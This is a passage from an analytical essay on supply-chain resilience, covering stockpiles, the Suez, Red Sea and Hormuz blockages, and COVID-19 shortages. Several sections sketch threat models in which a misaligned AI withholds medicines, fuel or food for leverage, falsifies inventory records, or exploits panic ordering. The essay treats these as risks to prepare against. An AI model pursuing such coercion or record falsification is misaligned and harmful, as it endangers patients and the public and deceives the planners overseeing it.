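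Having plenty of one product doesn't make up for the lack of another. If an operation needs 20 different items and a hospital has an independent 98% chance of having each one, it will have all 20 only about two-thirds of the time. Peter Gogalniceanu, a transplant surgeon, told the National Resilience Committee that most surgical robots come from single overseas suppliers. Without the staplers and other disposable parts that go with them, surgeons could not do some common prostate and kidney cancer operations.

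People may also be unable to get stock out fast enough. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve keeps crude oil in salt caverns, and its pumps can release at most about 4.4 million barrels a day. The United States uses about 20 million. A reserve of 400 million barrels equals 20 days of use, but at the maximum rate it would take 91 days to release and would meet about 22% of the country's needs during that time. If every other source stopped, the country would be short of the other 78% from the first day.

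Moving reserves usually takes lorries, drivers, diesel and software. Several food industry organisations told the National Audit Office that they did not know how much priority the government would give food transport if diesel ran short. The energy department has since agreed that critical parts of the food chain should be on its list of priority fuel users. Grain also has to be milled before anyone can bake with it, so Sweden is considering mobile mills to go with its new grain reserve.

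A stock's dependence on software matters most when the threat is a misaligned AI. Suppose a town's pharmacies have ten days' supply of a medicine and a regional warehouse has another 56. The town has 66 days' supply if staff can open the warehouse and load vans by hand, but only ten if the AI that stopped the deliveries also controls the warehouse and staff can't find or release the stock without it. A smaller store that staff can run with a paper list may protect people better than a larger one in an automated warehouse.

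### What governments are adding

Finland does the most to stockpile food. The government owns grain reserves that cover about nine months of consumption, and it pays private companies to store them under contracts it renews every four years. Part of the money comes from a tax on energy use. Sweden has started building its own grain reserve and is testing a programme of mobile generators for critical parts of the food chain.

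Switzerland has long required importers and other companies to keep reserve stocks. These cover about four and a half months' use of petrol, diesel and heating oil, and about three to four months' use of staples such as rice, wheat and cooking oil. The companies own the goods and rotate them through ordinary sales, which keeps the stock fresh and also means that their everyday software manages much of the reserve.

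In March 2025, the European Commission urged households to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. In July it published a stockpiling strategy to coordinate national reserves, without setting a binding number of days' supply. For a household with no food stored, three days' worth could be the most useful addition, because it is already where people need it and no AI can withhold it.

Many EU countries require companies to hold one to six months' supply of designated medicines, according to Food Industry Network's *UK supply chain unprepared for major shocks such as war, report warns*. Keith Ridge, a former chief pharmaceutical officer for England, said in October 2025 that Germany had six months' supply with manufacturers and other stockholders (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Former chief pharmaceutical officer concerned about lack of government policy*). Such rules need enforcement, and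 in September 2024 the French medicines agency announced fines totalling €8 million for 11 companies that had failed to keep their minimum stocks.

Britain has mostly left stockpiling to suppliers. The government says most of them comply with the eight-week stock rule for hospital medicines, and it is considering spot checks on the rest. The National Preparedness Commission calls compliance patchy in a report covered by Food Industry Network. No such rule applies to medicines that pharmacies dispense. In 2026, peers on the Public Services Committee urged the government to publish a list of critical medicines and explore stockpiling them, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Lords warn medicine shortages now a national security risk*.

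NHS Supply Chain has Treasury approval for a larger expansion, in which it plans to double the range of products it stocks and hold more of those at risk. Its chief executive expects building the warehouses and technology to take another two and a half to three years. The environment department concluded in 2024 that a full food emergency plan would cost too much for the level of risk, so it is working on a more basic one. The National Audit Office wants the department to look again at what other countries do, including stockpiling.

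Much of the argument is about who should pay for stockpiles. Mark Samuels, who heads a trade body for makers of generic medicines, told the National Resilience Committee that for about two-thirds of the NHS's generic medicines, a month's supply costs less than half the price of a first-class stamp. Manufacturers' margins at that price are thin, so they would struggle to fund a stockpile. But six months' supply of one of these medicines for one patient would cost less than three stamps, so a government could build a large stockpile cheaply if it was willing to pay for storage and replace what expired.

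A stronger objection is that countries compete for the same factories' output. If every country tried to build six months' stock within one year, factories would have to make 18 months' worth of medicine in 12. If they couldn't, the countries that bought first would cause shortages in the others. If countries built the stock over five years, factories would need to make only 10% more than usual.

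### What runs out first

Some goods run out quickly because they can't be stored for long. Molybdenum-99, a radioactive material that hospitals use in cancer scans, decays by half about every 66 hours, so about 17% of an unused stock is left after a week. Britain ran severely short in October 2024, when several of the reactors that make it were out of service at once. If deliveries stopped, shops would run out of fresh milk, bread and salad within days, and busy filling stations would run out of petrol.

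Prescription medicines would run out first for patients whose next pack was due. Most patients would have days or weeks left, and hospitals could draw on the supplier buffers if someone delivered them. Staples such as rice and flour would last longer. How soon a shortage does harm also depends on who needs the product. Adults can do without salad indefinitely, but a baby who depends on formula can't be fed from the grain reserve. Britain's environment department is exploring how to feed infants under six months during a national power cut, but the last spending review gave it no money specifically for this.

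An AI seeking leverage would gain most from controlling goods that are vital, scarce at home and hard to replace. Insulin fits this better than food in general. But insulin is compact, so a few vans could carry enough for a large town if people knew where the stock was.

Health officials would often not know how much medicine was in stock. The House of Lords committee's final report, *Medicines security* (2026), found that England's health department doesn't routinely monitor the stocks of wholesalers or manufacturers. Officials can see what is in hospital pharmacies, but in most hospitals someone has to walk to the wards to check the stock there. More than 10,000 community pharmacies have no central way to share their stock levels. One researcher told the committee that when hormone replacement therapy ran short, pharmacies had been reporting problems for six months before the department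 acted, because officials believed there was enough.

Food data have similar gaps. The UK government left household stockpiling out of its food security report because there were no public data on it. Its database of critical national infrastructure includes no food warehouses or other food sites, though officials hope to finish a first round of work on adding some by the end of 2026. Until then, an emergency team would have to ask companies during a crisis which cold stores mattered most, when the companies' own systems might be producing false data.

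No published figure shows what fraction of normal deliveries staff could keep going without the usual software. That fraction is the f in the formula for running out, and it determines how much stock is enough. If buying stays normal, people avoid a shortage when

f ≥ 1 − (days of cover ÷ days to recover)

If deliveries take 30 days to recover, a pharmacy with ten days of stock needs two-thirds of its normal deliveries during that time to avoid running out. One with three days of stock needs 90%, and one with 20 days needs a third.

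## What the blockages at Suez, in the Red Sea and at Hormuz showed

Three recent blockages of sea routes show how much of the normal flow of goods people can maintain when they lose the usual way of moving them. In March 2021, a container ship ran aground across the Suez Canal. From November 2023, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, threatened and attacked ships in the Red Sea, which leads to the canal from the south. The war that the United States and Israel have fought with Iran since 28 February 2026 nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

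| | Suez Canal, 2021 | Red Sea, from 2023 | Strait of Hormuz, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6 days | Over two and a half years, with traffic about half restored by October 2026 | Over three months, then a brief reopening and renewed disruption from July |
| Normal traffic | About 50 ships a day | Container ships with room for 1.29 million containers a week | About 20 million barrels of oil a day, plus gas and fertiliser |
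| Way round | Round Africa, though few ships took it | Round Africa | Pipelines for some of the oil, almost nothing for gas |
| Stocks used | Ordinary buffer stock | Ordinary buffer stock, until the first diverted ships arrived | 462 million barrels of oil by the end of October |
| Price effect | Oil up about 6% for a day | Shanghai to Rotterdam container rates roughly quadrupled in two months | Crude oil more than doubled |
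| Who went short | Syria | A few European car factories, and people in Sudan waiting for aid | Poor importers of fuel and gas, especially in South Asia |

### Six days at Suez

The *Ever Given*, a ship 400 metres long, blocked the canal from 23 to 29 March 2021. By the time tugs and dredgers freed it, 422 ships were waiting, and the last of them got through on 3 April, according to the canal authority. The queue took almost as long to clear as the blockage had lasted, because new ships kept arriving. If *a* ships arrive on a normal day and the reopened canal can pass *c*, then

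days to clear the queue = days blocked × a ÷ (c − a)

Spare capacity matters as much as a quick repair in recovering from a blockage. If 50 ships arrive each day and 100 can pass, the backlog from a six-day blockage takes another six days to clear. If only 60 can pass, it takes 30 days. A haulier that normally delivers 90 loads a day and can manage at most 100 would need 54 days to catch up after a six-day stoppage, unless customers cancelled orders or went elsewhere.

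Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, estimated that the *Ever Given* was holding up $9.6 billion of trade a day, or about $58 billion over the six days. The insurer Allianz put the cost to world trade at $6 billion to $10 billion a week, roughly a tenth as much. The estimates differ because Lloyd's List counted the full value of the goods that would have passed through the canal each day, and nearly all of them arrived in the end. The real losses came from spoiled food, idle factories, missed selling seasons, and extra fuel and wages.

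The price of a medicine can greatly understate the harm done when it doesn't arrive. Patients who need insulin can die without it, even though a carton is worth little as cargo.

The price of oil rose about 6% the day after the *Ever Given* ran aground and lost most of that gain a day later. Most countries had enough fuel in storage to wait. Syria was at war, under sanctions and dependent on oil shipped from Iran through the canal, and it started rationing fuel before the ship was free. The containers aboard the ship waited longest, because Egypt held it until July in a dispute over compensation.

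### The long way round Africa

Container lines began avoiding the Red Sea in December 2023. From early February 2024 to mid-2026, the weekly capacity of container ships using the Suez Canal averaged 141,000 standard containers, 11% of the 2023 level, according to MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026), citing the shipping association BIMCO. The Houthis caused this drop by attacking just over a hundred ships in two years. Owners and insurers rerouted the rest to avoid the risk.

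The detour adds roughly ten days to two weeks to a voyage between Asia and northern Europe. Most of the harm from such a delay comes at the start. If a ship leaves Shanghai every Monday and each voyage now takes 12 days longer, the first diverted ship reaches Rotterdam 12 days late, but after that a ship arrives every week as before. A factory with 12 extra days of parts in stock would hardly be affected. Tesla's factory near Berlin did not have enough and stopped most production for two weeks from late January 2024. Volvo stopped its plant in Ghent for three days while it waited for gearboxes.

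Keeping up weekly arrivals on a longer route takes more ships. A weekly service with an 11-week round trip needs 11 ships, and if the detour stretches the trip to 14 weeks, it needs 14. BIMCO estimates that the diversions raised worldwide demand for container ships by about 10%. Shipping lines could meet this demand because shipyards were delivering many new ships that the lines had ordered before the attacks. If the fleet had already been in full use, some cargo would have stayed on the quay.

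The price of sending a 40-foot container from Shanghai to Rotterdam rose from under $1,200 in late November 2023 to nearly $5,000 two months later. For a container holding 8,000 pairs of shoes, the increase adds less than 50 cents a pair. World container volumes kept growing even though ships were still sailing round Africa and the war had cut trade with the Gulf. Volumes in the first four months of 2026 were 5.1% higher than a year earlier, according to MarineLink's *Markets* (2026).

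The Red Sea is the best evidence that the world can absorb a long blockage when another route exists, but the disruption still hurt Egypt and Sudan. Egypt's prime minister says the turmoil cut canal revenue by more than $6 billion a year (Ncube, 2026, *Suez Canal Revenue Still Far Below Peak, Egypt Says*). Millions of people in Sudan were hungry, and aid from Asia had to go around Africa, through the Mediterranean and south through the canal to reach a port on the Red Sea.

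Ships have been slow to return to the Suez Canal. Industriemagazin's *Suezkanal zurück auf Null* (*Suez Canal back to zero*) reported that new attacks on tankers had ended hopes of a return to normal. But on 6 July the shipping lines Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced that one joint service would go back through the canal, and lines have since rerouted 16 services. In the first two weeks of October, container capacity through the canal rose above half its 2023 level for the first time since the attacks began.

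Measures of this recovery vary widely. BIMCO found that in early October the canal carried 36% of the container capacity that went either through it or round the Cape, compared with 8% during the diversions and 80% before them. Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal* gives a much higher figure because it counts only the ships assigned to that trade. The Japanese line Ocean Network Express sent a ship through in mid-November, according to Ship & Bunker's *ONE Returns to Suez Canal as Container Lines Gradually Resume Transits* (2026). The lines are returning even though the Houthis have advanced around Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the Red Sea's southern end, according to gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026).

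### Hormuz in the spring of 2026

Oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz fell from around 20 million barrels a day before the war to an average of 2.7 million in March, April and May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The missing 17.3 million barrels a day were about a sixth of what the world normally uses. The IEA calls this the largest supply disruption in the history of energy markets.

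The Hormuz blockage came at a lucky time, because oil supply had exceeded demand for a year and the world had 8.2 billion barrels in storage. Tankers that had already left the Gulf also kept arriving, for a few days in India and for about three weeks in Japan.

Oil prices rose well before stocks ran out. Dated Brent, a benchmark for North Sea crude, reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than twice its pre-war level. When people expect a shortage, buyers have a reason to buy early and holders have a reason to keep their oil. An open threat to deliveries can therefore start to hurt people much sooner than days of cover suggest. Secret interference would not have this effect, because buyers can't react to a shortage they don't expect.

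World oil stocks fell by about 250 million barrels over March and April, or 4 million a day, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May. In its April report, the agency estimated that stocks outside the Gulf had fallen by 205 million barrels in March alone, but world stocks by only 85 million, because oil that could not leave the Gulf was piling up there. It later raised its estimate of the worldwide fall.

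An economist at the consultancy Capital Economics warned in May that commercial stocks could become critically low by the end of June, as DW's *Iran war* (2026) reports. At 4 million barrels a day, 8.2 billion barrels would last more than five years, but much of that oil was in pipelines, on ships or in government reserves, or was the wrong kind of oil in the wrong country.

### How fast a reserve can help

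On 11 March, the 32 members of the IEA agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the largest release they had ever made. That equals 23 days of the flow lost at Hormuz, but no country can put its whole share on the market at once. The United States pledged 172 million barrels over about 120 days:

172 million ÷ 120 ≈ 1.4 million barrels a day

This would replace about 8% of the missing oil. In May, all the members' releases together added 2.5 million barrels a day, or about 14%.

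The release also slowed. Members had delivered about 164 million barrels by mid-May, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*, and about 325 million by 7 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026), an average of about 1.5 million a day over seven months. Governments still held around 1.1 billion barrels in October, but they were wary of releasing them. France's finance minister said in May that stocks were finite and that governments could not release more without knowing how long the conflict would last. A reserve can cover a shortage for a while, but its owners may hold some of it back when they don't know how long the shortage will last.

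### Pipelines, new suppliers and China

Saudi Arabia has a pipeline across the country to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea, and raised exports there from 2 million barrels a day before the war to more than 5 million in early June. The United Arab Emirates used its own pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the strait, and drew on a large underground store nearby. From April, it also sent more tankers through the strait itself, close to the coast of Oman, with their transponders off to make them harder to find. By early June, its exports were back to almost 85% of the pre-war level.

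Producers around the Atlantic, led by the United States, shipped an extra 3.5 million barrels of crude a day, mostly to Asia. Europe had bought most of its imported jet fuel from the Middle East, so its refineries shifted output toward jet fuel, and a new refinery in Nigeria exported more.

These changes did not make up for the lost exports. Gulf exports by all routes had averaged 24 million barrels a day before the war, and figures in the IEA's July report imply that they were about 9.6 million in May, or 40% of the pre-war average. This 40% is a measured value of *f*, the fraction of deliveries that people can keep going, for an industry with pipelines, large budgets and skilled planners during a war.

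The alternatives to Hormuz also depended on other chokepoints. Oil that leaves Yanbu for Asia has to pass the Houthis at Bab el-Mandeb or go north through Suez. The number of oil tankers using the canal rose by almost a third in April, according to Bloomberg's *Suez Canal Gets Oil-Tanker Boost Amid Hormuz Strait Shutdown* (2026). If the Houthis had closed the Red Sea to tankers that month, the detour round Hormuz would have been much longer for Asian buyers.

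China probably did more to ease the market than the emergency release did. It had spent months buying far more oil than it used and storing the surplus. Between February and May, it cut its crude imports by 40%, or 4.6 million barrels a day, nearly twice what the IEA release was adding in May. The cargoes it didn't buy could go to other buyers, such as refineries in Korea. Chinese refineries ran at lower rates, people and firms used less fuel, and stored oil covered some of the rest.

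No treaty obliged China to do this. If it had instead bought an extra million barrels a day to be safe, other countries would have had 5.6 million fewer each day than they did. Hormuz is therefore weaker evidence of resilience than it first appears, because so much depended on one large buyer having full tanks and choosing to use them. Japan, Korea and India also cut their imports, by a total of about 3.7 million barrels a day from February to April, though they had much less in storage.

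The rest of the adjustment came from people using less oil. World demand in the second quarter was about 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Some of the reduction was harmless, such as skipped flights, but some came from factories that lacked the raw materials to make plastic.

### June to December

In mid-June, the United States and Iran agreed to end the war. OE Digital reported that Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its naval blockade. Trapped tankers rushed out, and by early July crude had fallen to $68 a barrel, slightly below its pre-war price.

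The ceasefire broke down on 7 and 8 July, and the strait was effectively closed again. Crude rose as high as $105 on 23 July, and world stocks fell by 69 million barrels that month, according to the IEA's August report. But the second closure was milder than the first. Gulf exports fell to around 12 million barrels a day later in July, compared with less than 10 million in May, partly because the pipelines and the route along the Omani coast were already in use, so people could adapt faster than they had the first time.

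Traffic recovered unevenly in the autumn. Oil shipments through the strait averaged 11.8 million barrels a day in October, almost 60% of normal (Waters, *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*). World supply exceeded demand that month for the first time since the war began, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels. But they were still 462 million barrels below their level at the start of the war, and stocks on land were still falling (崔, 2026, *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, Xinhua).

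Attacks on tankers increased again in November, but an average of more than 26 tankers a day still passed through the strait up to 19 November, more than on most days in October, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026). On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported far less traffic, but it counts only ships with their transponders on. That count alone makes the strait look almost empty. Analysts can tell that it wasn't by comparing the count with independent records, such as how much oil arrives at other ports.

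Diesel stayed scarce long after crude became easier to get. Fighting had damaged refineries in the Gulf, and Ukrainian attacks had damaged others in Russia, so refiners could not quickly turn the extra crude into fuel. Diesel prices were at record highs in many countries in early October, seven months after the strait first closed. Shortages can also lead allies to threaten to withhold supplies from each other. President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other rich countries released more of their own (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). The G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel, and the IEA agreed to speed up its release and put diesel first.

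Releases also leave less for the next emergency. In October, a federal watchdog warned that the American reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size, according to Occhino (2026), in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*.

### Who went short

When a good is scarce, buyers with more money can usually outbid the rest. Crude averaged about $120 a barrel in April, compared with about $70 before the war. At that price, a country that imports 500,000 barrels a day would have to pay an extra $25 million a day. A rich country can borrow the money or draw on its reserves, but a poor one may have to use less oil.

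Governments in Asia began saving fuel in the spring. The Philippines shortened the working week and Pakistan cut back on transport. In September, Pakistan reduced the fuel allowance for official vehicles and banned state purchases of vehicles, foreign trips by officials and official dinners, according to Reuters' *Pakistan announces austerity measures to conserve fuel as Gulf conflict spirals* (2026). These measures were mild forms of rationing, but Pakistan was also facing gas and power shortages.

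Bangladesh suffered more. Gas shortages caused blackouts and shut factories, and foreign buyers cancelled clothing orders, according to The Straits Times' *Energy disruption hits Bangladesh and Pakistan as Gulf crisis worsens* (2026). Pakistan started a fuel subsidy on 16 September, but registration problems and small payments left many people struggling.

Gas was harder to replace than oil. Qatar cools its gas into a liquid and exports it by ship, but all its terminals are inside the Gulf, so the ships had no detour. Importers keep little liquefied gas in reserve because it slowly boils away in storage. Shell estimated that by mid-September the world had lost about 36 million tonnes of it from the Middle East, almost a tenth of what all countries normally trade in a year. Bangladesh had little in storage and had to go without the lost supply.

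The harm from a fertiliser shortage can take months to appear. Gulf factories turn natural gas into urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, and normally supply about a third of the urea traded between countries. A farmer who can't get urea in April can still plant a crop, and the fields may look almost normal for weeks. The loss comes at harvest, and grain stocks can further delay its effect on food prices. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz in June would not help a crop that needed nitrogen in April. Countries such as Bangladesh, which makes some of its own urea from gas, can lose both imported fertiliser and the gas they need to make their own.

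Withholding fuel would therefore give an AI only slow and unreliable leverage over a rich country, because the country could buy fuel that others needed. The people who suffered first would often live elsewhere and have no say over whether anyone met the AI's demands. A poor country with little fuel in storage would be easier to coerce but would have less to offer an AI that wanted chips or data centres.

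### When the planners are the problem

In all three cases, everyone knew where the blockage was, so ships could avoid that canal or strait and insurers could price the risk. The people planning the detours could also trust their own tools. When Saudi Arabia sent more oil to Yanbu, its engineers trusted their readings of how full the tanks were and which pumps were working.

A fuel company whose planning AI had turned against it could not trust its records in this way. It might have a second port and spare tankers but not know it could use them, because the AI had listed full tanks as empty or assigned the tankers to nonexistent cargoes.

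High prices would still give outsiders some warning. A trader in Singapore can send a cargo of fuel where it will earn more without knowing why fuel is short there, and one firm's AI would struggle to hide a shortage from the whole market. Prices give less warning for medicines that hospitals buy at fixed contract prices, since a shortage may not raise them.

In other ways, a software stoppage would be easier to deal with than the Hormuz blockage. It would leave vehicles, roads and depots intact, disconnecting a server might end it, and drivers would not have to risk their lives as tanker crews did to pass through the strait.

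The blockages also left most of the world able to help. American oil producers, Nigerian refiners and ships with room for more cargo were outside the blocked routes. If every importer had needed the same extra oil on the same day and had nothing in storage, an open route around the strait would have helped little.

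## What COVID-19 showed about simultaneous shortages

When a strait closes, suppliers elsewhere can help. In the spring of 2020 few could, because buyers in nearly every country wanted the same masks and medicines while illness and lockdowns kept workers away from the factories that made them. Air freight capacity also fell just as hospitals urgently needed masks, because much air freight travels on passenger planes and airlines had stopped most flights.

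The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks such strains with its Global Supply Chain Pressure Index, which combines data on transport and manufacturing. Zero is the long-run average, and each point is one standard deviation (PYMNTS, *Fed Data Shows Global Supply Chain Pressure Hits 4-Year High*). The index jumped in the spring of 2020, eased by the autumn and then climbed to a record of about 4.4 in December 2021. Two months before that peak, nearly all the firms in the bank's regional surveys had at least some trouble getting supplies (Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog). By May 2023 the index had dropped to a record low of −1.58 (Trading Economics, *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index*).

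The Hormuz crisis pushed the index only to 1.81 in May 2026, according to Derby's *NY Fed says supply chain pressures eased in June* (2026). It stood at 1.28 in September, the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *紐約聯儲行指9月全球供應鏈壓力上升* (2026). By this measure, the largest oil disruption on record strained supply chains less than half as much as the pandemic did. But the index covers freight and factories, so it would barely reflect gas shortages in Bangladeshi households.

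### Groceries in the spring of 2020

*Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) studied about 17,000 British households that scanned everything they bought. Spending on staples such as tinned food, pasta and rice began to climb at the end of February, peaked on 14 March at over 80% above the same day in 2019, and was close to normal again when lockdown began on 23 March.

Most of the increase came from more households than usual buying these goods, each buying only slightly more, and not from the few greedy shoppers newspapers blamed. If 20 households in 100 usually buy pasta in a given week and 30 do so, sales rise by half even if nobody takes a second packet. Purchase limits do little to prevent this, so in the 30 categories where demand rose most, a limit of two items per visit would have cut the average increase only from 44% to 34%. Richer households also stocked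 up more, with the top social group buying 54% more of these goods than usual and the bottom group 33% more.

American shops took longer to refill. About 70% of grocery stores were out of toilet paper for part of the day on 23 March, 73% on 12 April and 48% a week later (NCSolutions, *The TP Story Rolls On*). The typical stock-out rate across packaged food rose by about 130% after 15 March (McLaughlin, Stevens and colleagues, *Stocking up and stocking out*, 2023), though the economist Jayson Lusk points out in *Grocery store stock-out rates* that the rates were still fairly low. Stores generally coped with a surge of one or two weeks but ran short when demand stayed high for three or more. By the last week of May, 68% of shoppers found all the food and drink they wanted (NPD Group, *Nearly 70% of Grocery Shoppers Can Now Find the Foods They Want*, 2020).

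The range of goods on sale recovered much more slowly. *What Can Stockouts Tell Us About Inflation?* (Cavallo and Kryvtsov, 2021) tracked the websites of large retailers in seven countries daily. In the United States, the share of products marked as out of stock rose from 12% to 22% in March 2020 and returned to normal by November. But retailers had also removed about a fifth of their products from sale, and the number on offer was still down by about a fifth in May 2021. A smaller range can increase food production, because a factory that makes three shapes of pasta spends less time changing its machines than one that makes ten.

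Food kept reaching American shops. Retail food sales, adjusted for inflation, were roughly 10% higher over the first two years of the pandemic than before it, according to *National Trends in Food Retail Sales During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Some of that food replaced restaurant meals, so the increase doesn't mean that people ate more.

### Meat plants

American meat plants are large, and people work close together in them. One pork plant in Sioux Falls accounted for 4% of the country's daily pig slaughter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Disrupts U.S. Meat Supply; Producer Prices Tumble*. The plant closed in April 2020 when the virus spread among its workers. At least 15 plants had closed by 27 April, and others slowed down to keep workers apart.

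In the week ending 2 May, plants slaughtered only 65% as many cattle and pigs as in the same week of 2019, according to *COVID-19 and the U.S. Meat and Poultry Supply Chains* (Vaiknoras, Hahn and colleagues, 2022). From June, slaughter was back above 90% of 2019 levels. The Kansas City Fed's *COVID-19 Updates & Key Demand Drivers for Agriculture* (2020) reports that by the third week of June, beef plants were using about 95% of their earlier capacity and pork plants 92%.

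Meat became scarce in shops while farmers had too many animals. Wholesale beef and pork prices rose, but cattle and pig prices stayed low because slaughter plants couldn't take the animals, and farmers had to keep feeding them. The backlog outlasted the plant closures because reopened plants could work only slightly faster than normal, just as ships still queued at Suez after the canal reopened because it could take only so many at a time. If plants slaughter 20% fewer animals than usual for eight weeks and then run at 5% above normal, they need 32 weeks to catch up.

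Large stocks in cold storage probably helped shops through April and May 2020. Americans had spent over half their food money away from home before the pandemic but only 34% in April, which freed up food meant for restaurants. This food helped shops less than its quantity would suggest. For example, suppliers typically froze restaurant chicken in 40-pound units, while shops sold it fresh in trays of a few pounds.

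The plants' quick recovery harmed workers. By the end of May, 16,233 of them at 239 meat plants had caught the virus and 86 had died.

### Masks, hospital drugs and export bans

Protective equipment was much harder to replace than food. In late March 2020, 48% of the American health facilities in one survey were out or nearly out of N95 masks, according to *Cost-effectiveness and return on investment of protecting health workers*. China, a major exporter, had already started keeping more of its masks and importing others to fight its own outbreak.

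Governments then made the shortage worse for one another. By 23 April, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports because of the pandemic, according to a World Trade Organization (WTO) staff note, *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Most of the restrictions covered medical goods, but some covered food or toilet paper. France and Germany banned exports of protective equipment to other EU members until the European Commission introduced joint rules (*Public Healthcare Procurement Strategies in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Few governments had formally notified the WTO of their restrictions, so a hospital looking for a new supplier often couldn't tell whether that supplier was still allowed to export.

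Factories increased production quickly once they could work. China produced 38 times as many N95 masks in April as in February, and 34 times as many masks of other kinds, according to *Chinese whispers*. The lockdown had shut many factories in February, so output started unusually low, but the increase was still very large.

Hospital drugs also ran short. In the spring of 2020, French intensive-care units used twice their normal amounts of the sedatives propofol and midazolam, and four times their normal amount of the muscle relaxants given to patients on ventilators. Postponing operations didn't free enough of these drugs to cover the increase (*Redistribution of critical drugs in shortage during the first wave of COVID-19*). *Drug Shortages Prior to and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that supply disruptions in the United States rose at the start of the pandemic and returned to earlier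 levels after May 2020. Brazil still had severe shortages that summer, when 24 of 25 surveyed states lacked muscle relaxants for putting patients on ventilators (*One Year of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in Brazil*).

### Ports and containers in 2021 and 2022

People who couldn't go to restaurants or on holiday bought furniture, computers and exercise bikes instead, and much of it came from Asia by ship. Container ships rarely had to wait at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach before the pandemic, but a record 109 were queuing there on 9 January 2022. The queue didn't disappear until that November.

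Delays reduce shipping capacity even when no ships or containers are lost. A container that takes 60 days to go from Asia to America and back makes about six round trips a year. If it waits an extra 20 days at ports and warehouses, it makes about four and a half, so the same stock of containers carries a quarter less. Empty containers also piled up in America and Europe while exporters in Asia couldn't get any. Carriers earned so much on the trip from Asia that they often hurried containers back empty instead of waiting for American farmers to fill them.

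The shipping consultancy Drewry's average price for moving a 40-foot container peaked at $10,377 in September 2021, compared with $1,420 in 2019. Shipping lines had almost no spare ships in 2021, unlike during the Red Sea diversions, so higher prices could do little except determine whose goods went first. An importer of medical gloves might have been able to pay seven times the 2019 rate, but an importer of cheap garden chairs could not.

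### How a small shortfall grew

Hospitals and firms hoarded supplies, as shoppers did. In Canada, patients and hospitals bought several months' worth of some drugs instead of the usual few days or weeks, according to *How Can Health Systems Better Prepare for the Next Pandemic?*. Salbutamol, which opens the airways of people with asthma, was officially in shortage by 17 April 2020.

Orders can grow without anyone wanting a larger stock. Suppose ten hospitals each need 100 boxes of gloves a week and their supplier can make only 900, so it fills 90% of every order. A hospital that notices this orders 111 boxes in order to receive 100. When all ten do it, the supplier can fill only 81% of each order, and every hospital still gets 90 boxes. If they keep adjusting, then

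next order = last order × (total need ÷ total supply)

and orders grow by 11% each time. After seven rounds each hospital is ordering 209 boxes, though its need hasn't changed. A buyer who places the same order with three suppliers, meaning to cancel two, has much the same effect.

The supplier can't tell from its order book how much of this demand is real. It may turn away a clinic that ordered honestly, or build a factory to meet demand that will disappear when the shortage ends. Something similar happened with computer chips. Carmakers cancelled orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected a long slump, and chip factories gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered within months, carmakers had to wait behind other customers, and buyers of all kinds began ordering more than they needed. The US Department of Commerce found that a typical chip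 buyer's stock of the scarcest types had fallen from 40 days' use in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Some shortages lasted into 2023.

An AI that wanted to cause a serious shortage might therefore need to hold back only a few goods at each of many suppliers at once, as long as customers noticed and made the shortage worse by ordering extra. But the AI would have little control over who went short, because that would depend on who panicked first and who could pay.

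### When the forecasts failed

Most forecasting programs assume that the near future will resemble the past. A simple one might use the rule

new forecast = 0.2 × latest sales + 0.8 × old forecast

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 jars of pasta sauce a week, then sells 175 in each of two weeks, and then only 80 as customers use up what they have stored. After the first week of the surge, the program forecasts 115 jars, which is 60 too few. After the second, it forecasts 127, which is 47 too many. Both errors occur because the program reacts too late. Empty shelves add to the problem, since a shop that has run out records no sales, and a program that uses only sales data will then underestimate demand.

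More elaborate models had the same weakness, even when retailers used different software, because they had all been trained on ordinary years and had seen no data like that of March 2020. A company that supplied sauces to shops in India had to get help with its automated inventory system after bulk orders threw off its restocking forecasts.

Amazon's software normally decides most of what the company reorders, but in March 2020 managers stepped in with a much cruder rule. On 17 March, Amazon told its suppliers and the independent merchants who sell through its site that its warehouses would take new stock only of household staples, medical supplies and other high-demand goods until 5 April. Managers had chosen six broad product categories, including groceries, baby products and pet supplies. The rule freed space and workers for essentials, but merchants who sold anything else couldn't restock,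 and customers waited weeks for some goods.

Hospital pharmacists did more detailed work by hand. In *CTSA pharmacies*, a survey of 47 pharmacies at American research hospitals, 31 reported drug shortages. Staff had to track their stock of each drug daily and predict how much they would use, which took a lot of labour. They also depended on what manufacturers told them. *The unreliability of estimated release dates in hospital drug shortage management*, a case study of one hospital pharmacy operation, found that pharmacists couldn't rely on manufacturers' estimates of when scarce drugs would return.

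Amazon's managers and the pharmacists knew from the news that something was wrong, and they could still trust their stock records. A misaligned AI could hide the problem from planners and make their records unreliable.

### Who waited longest

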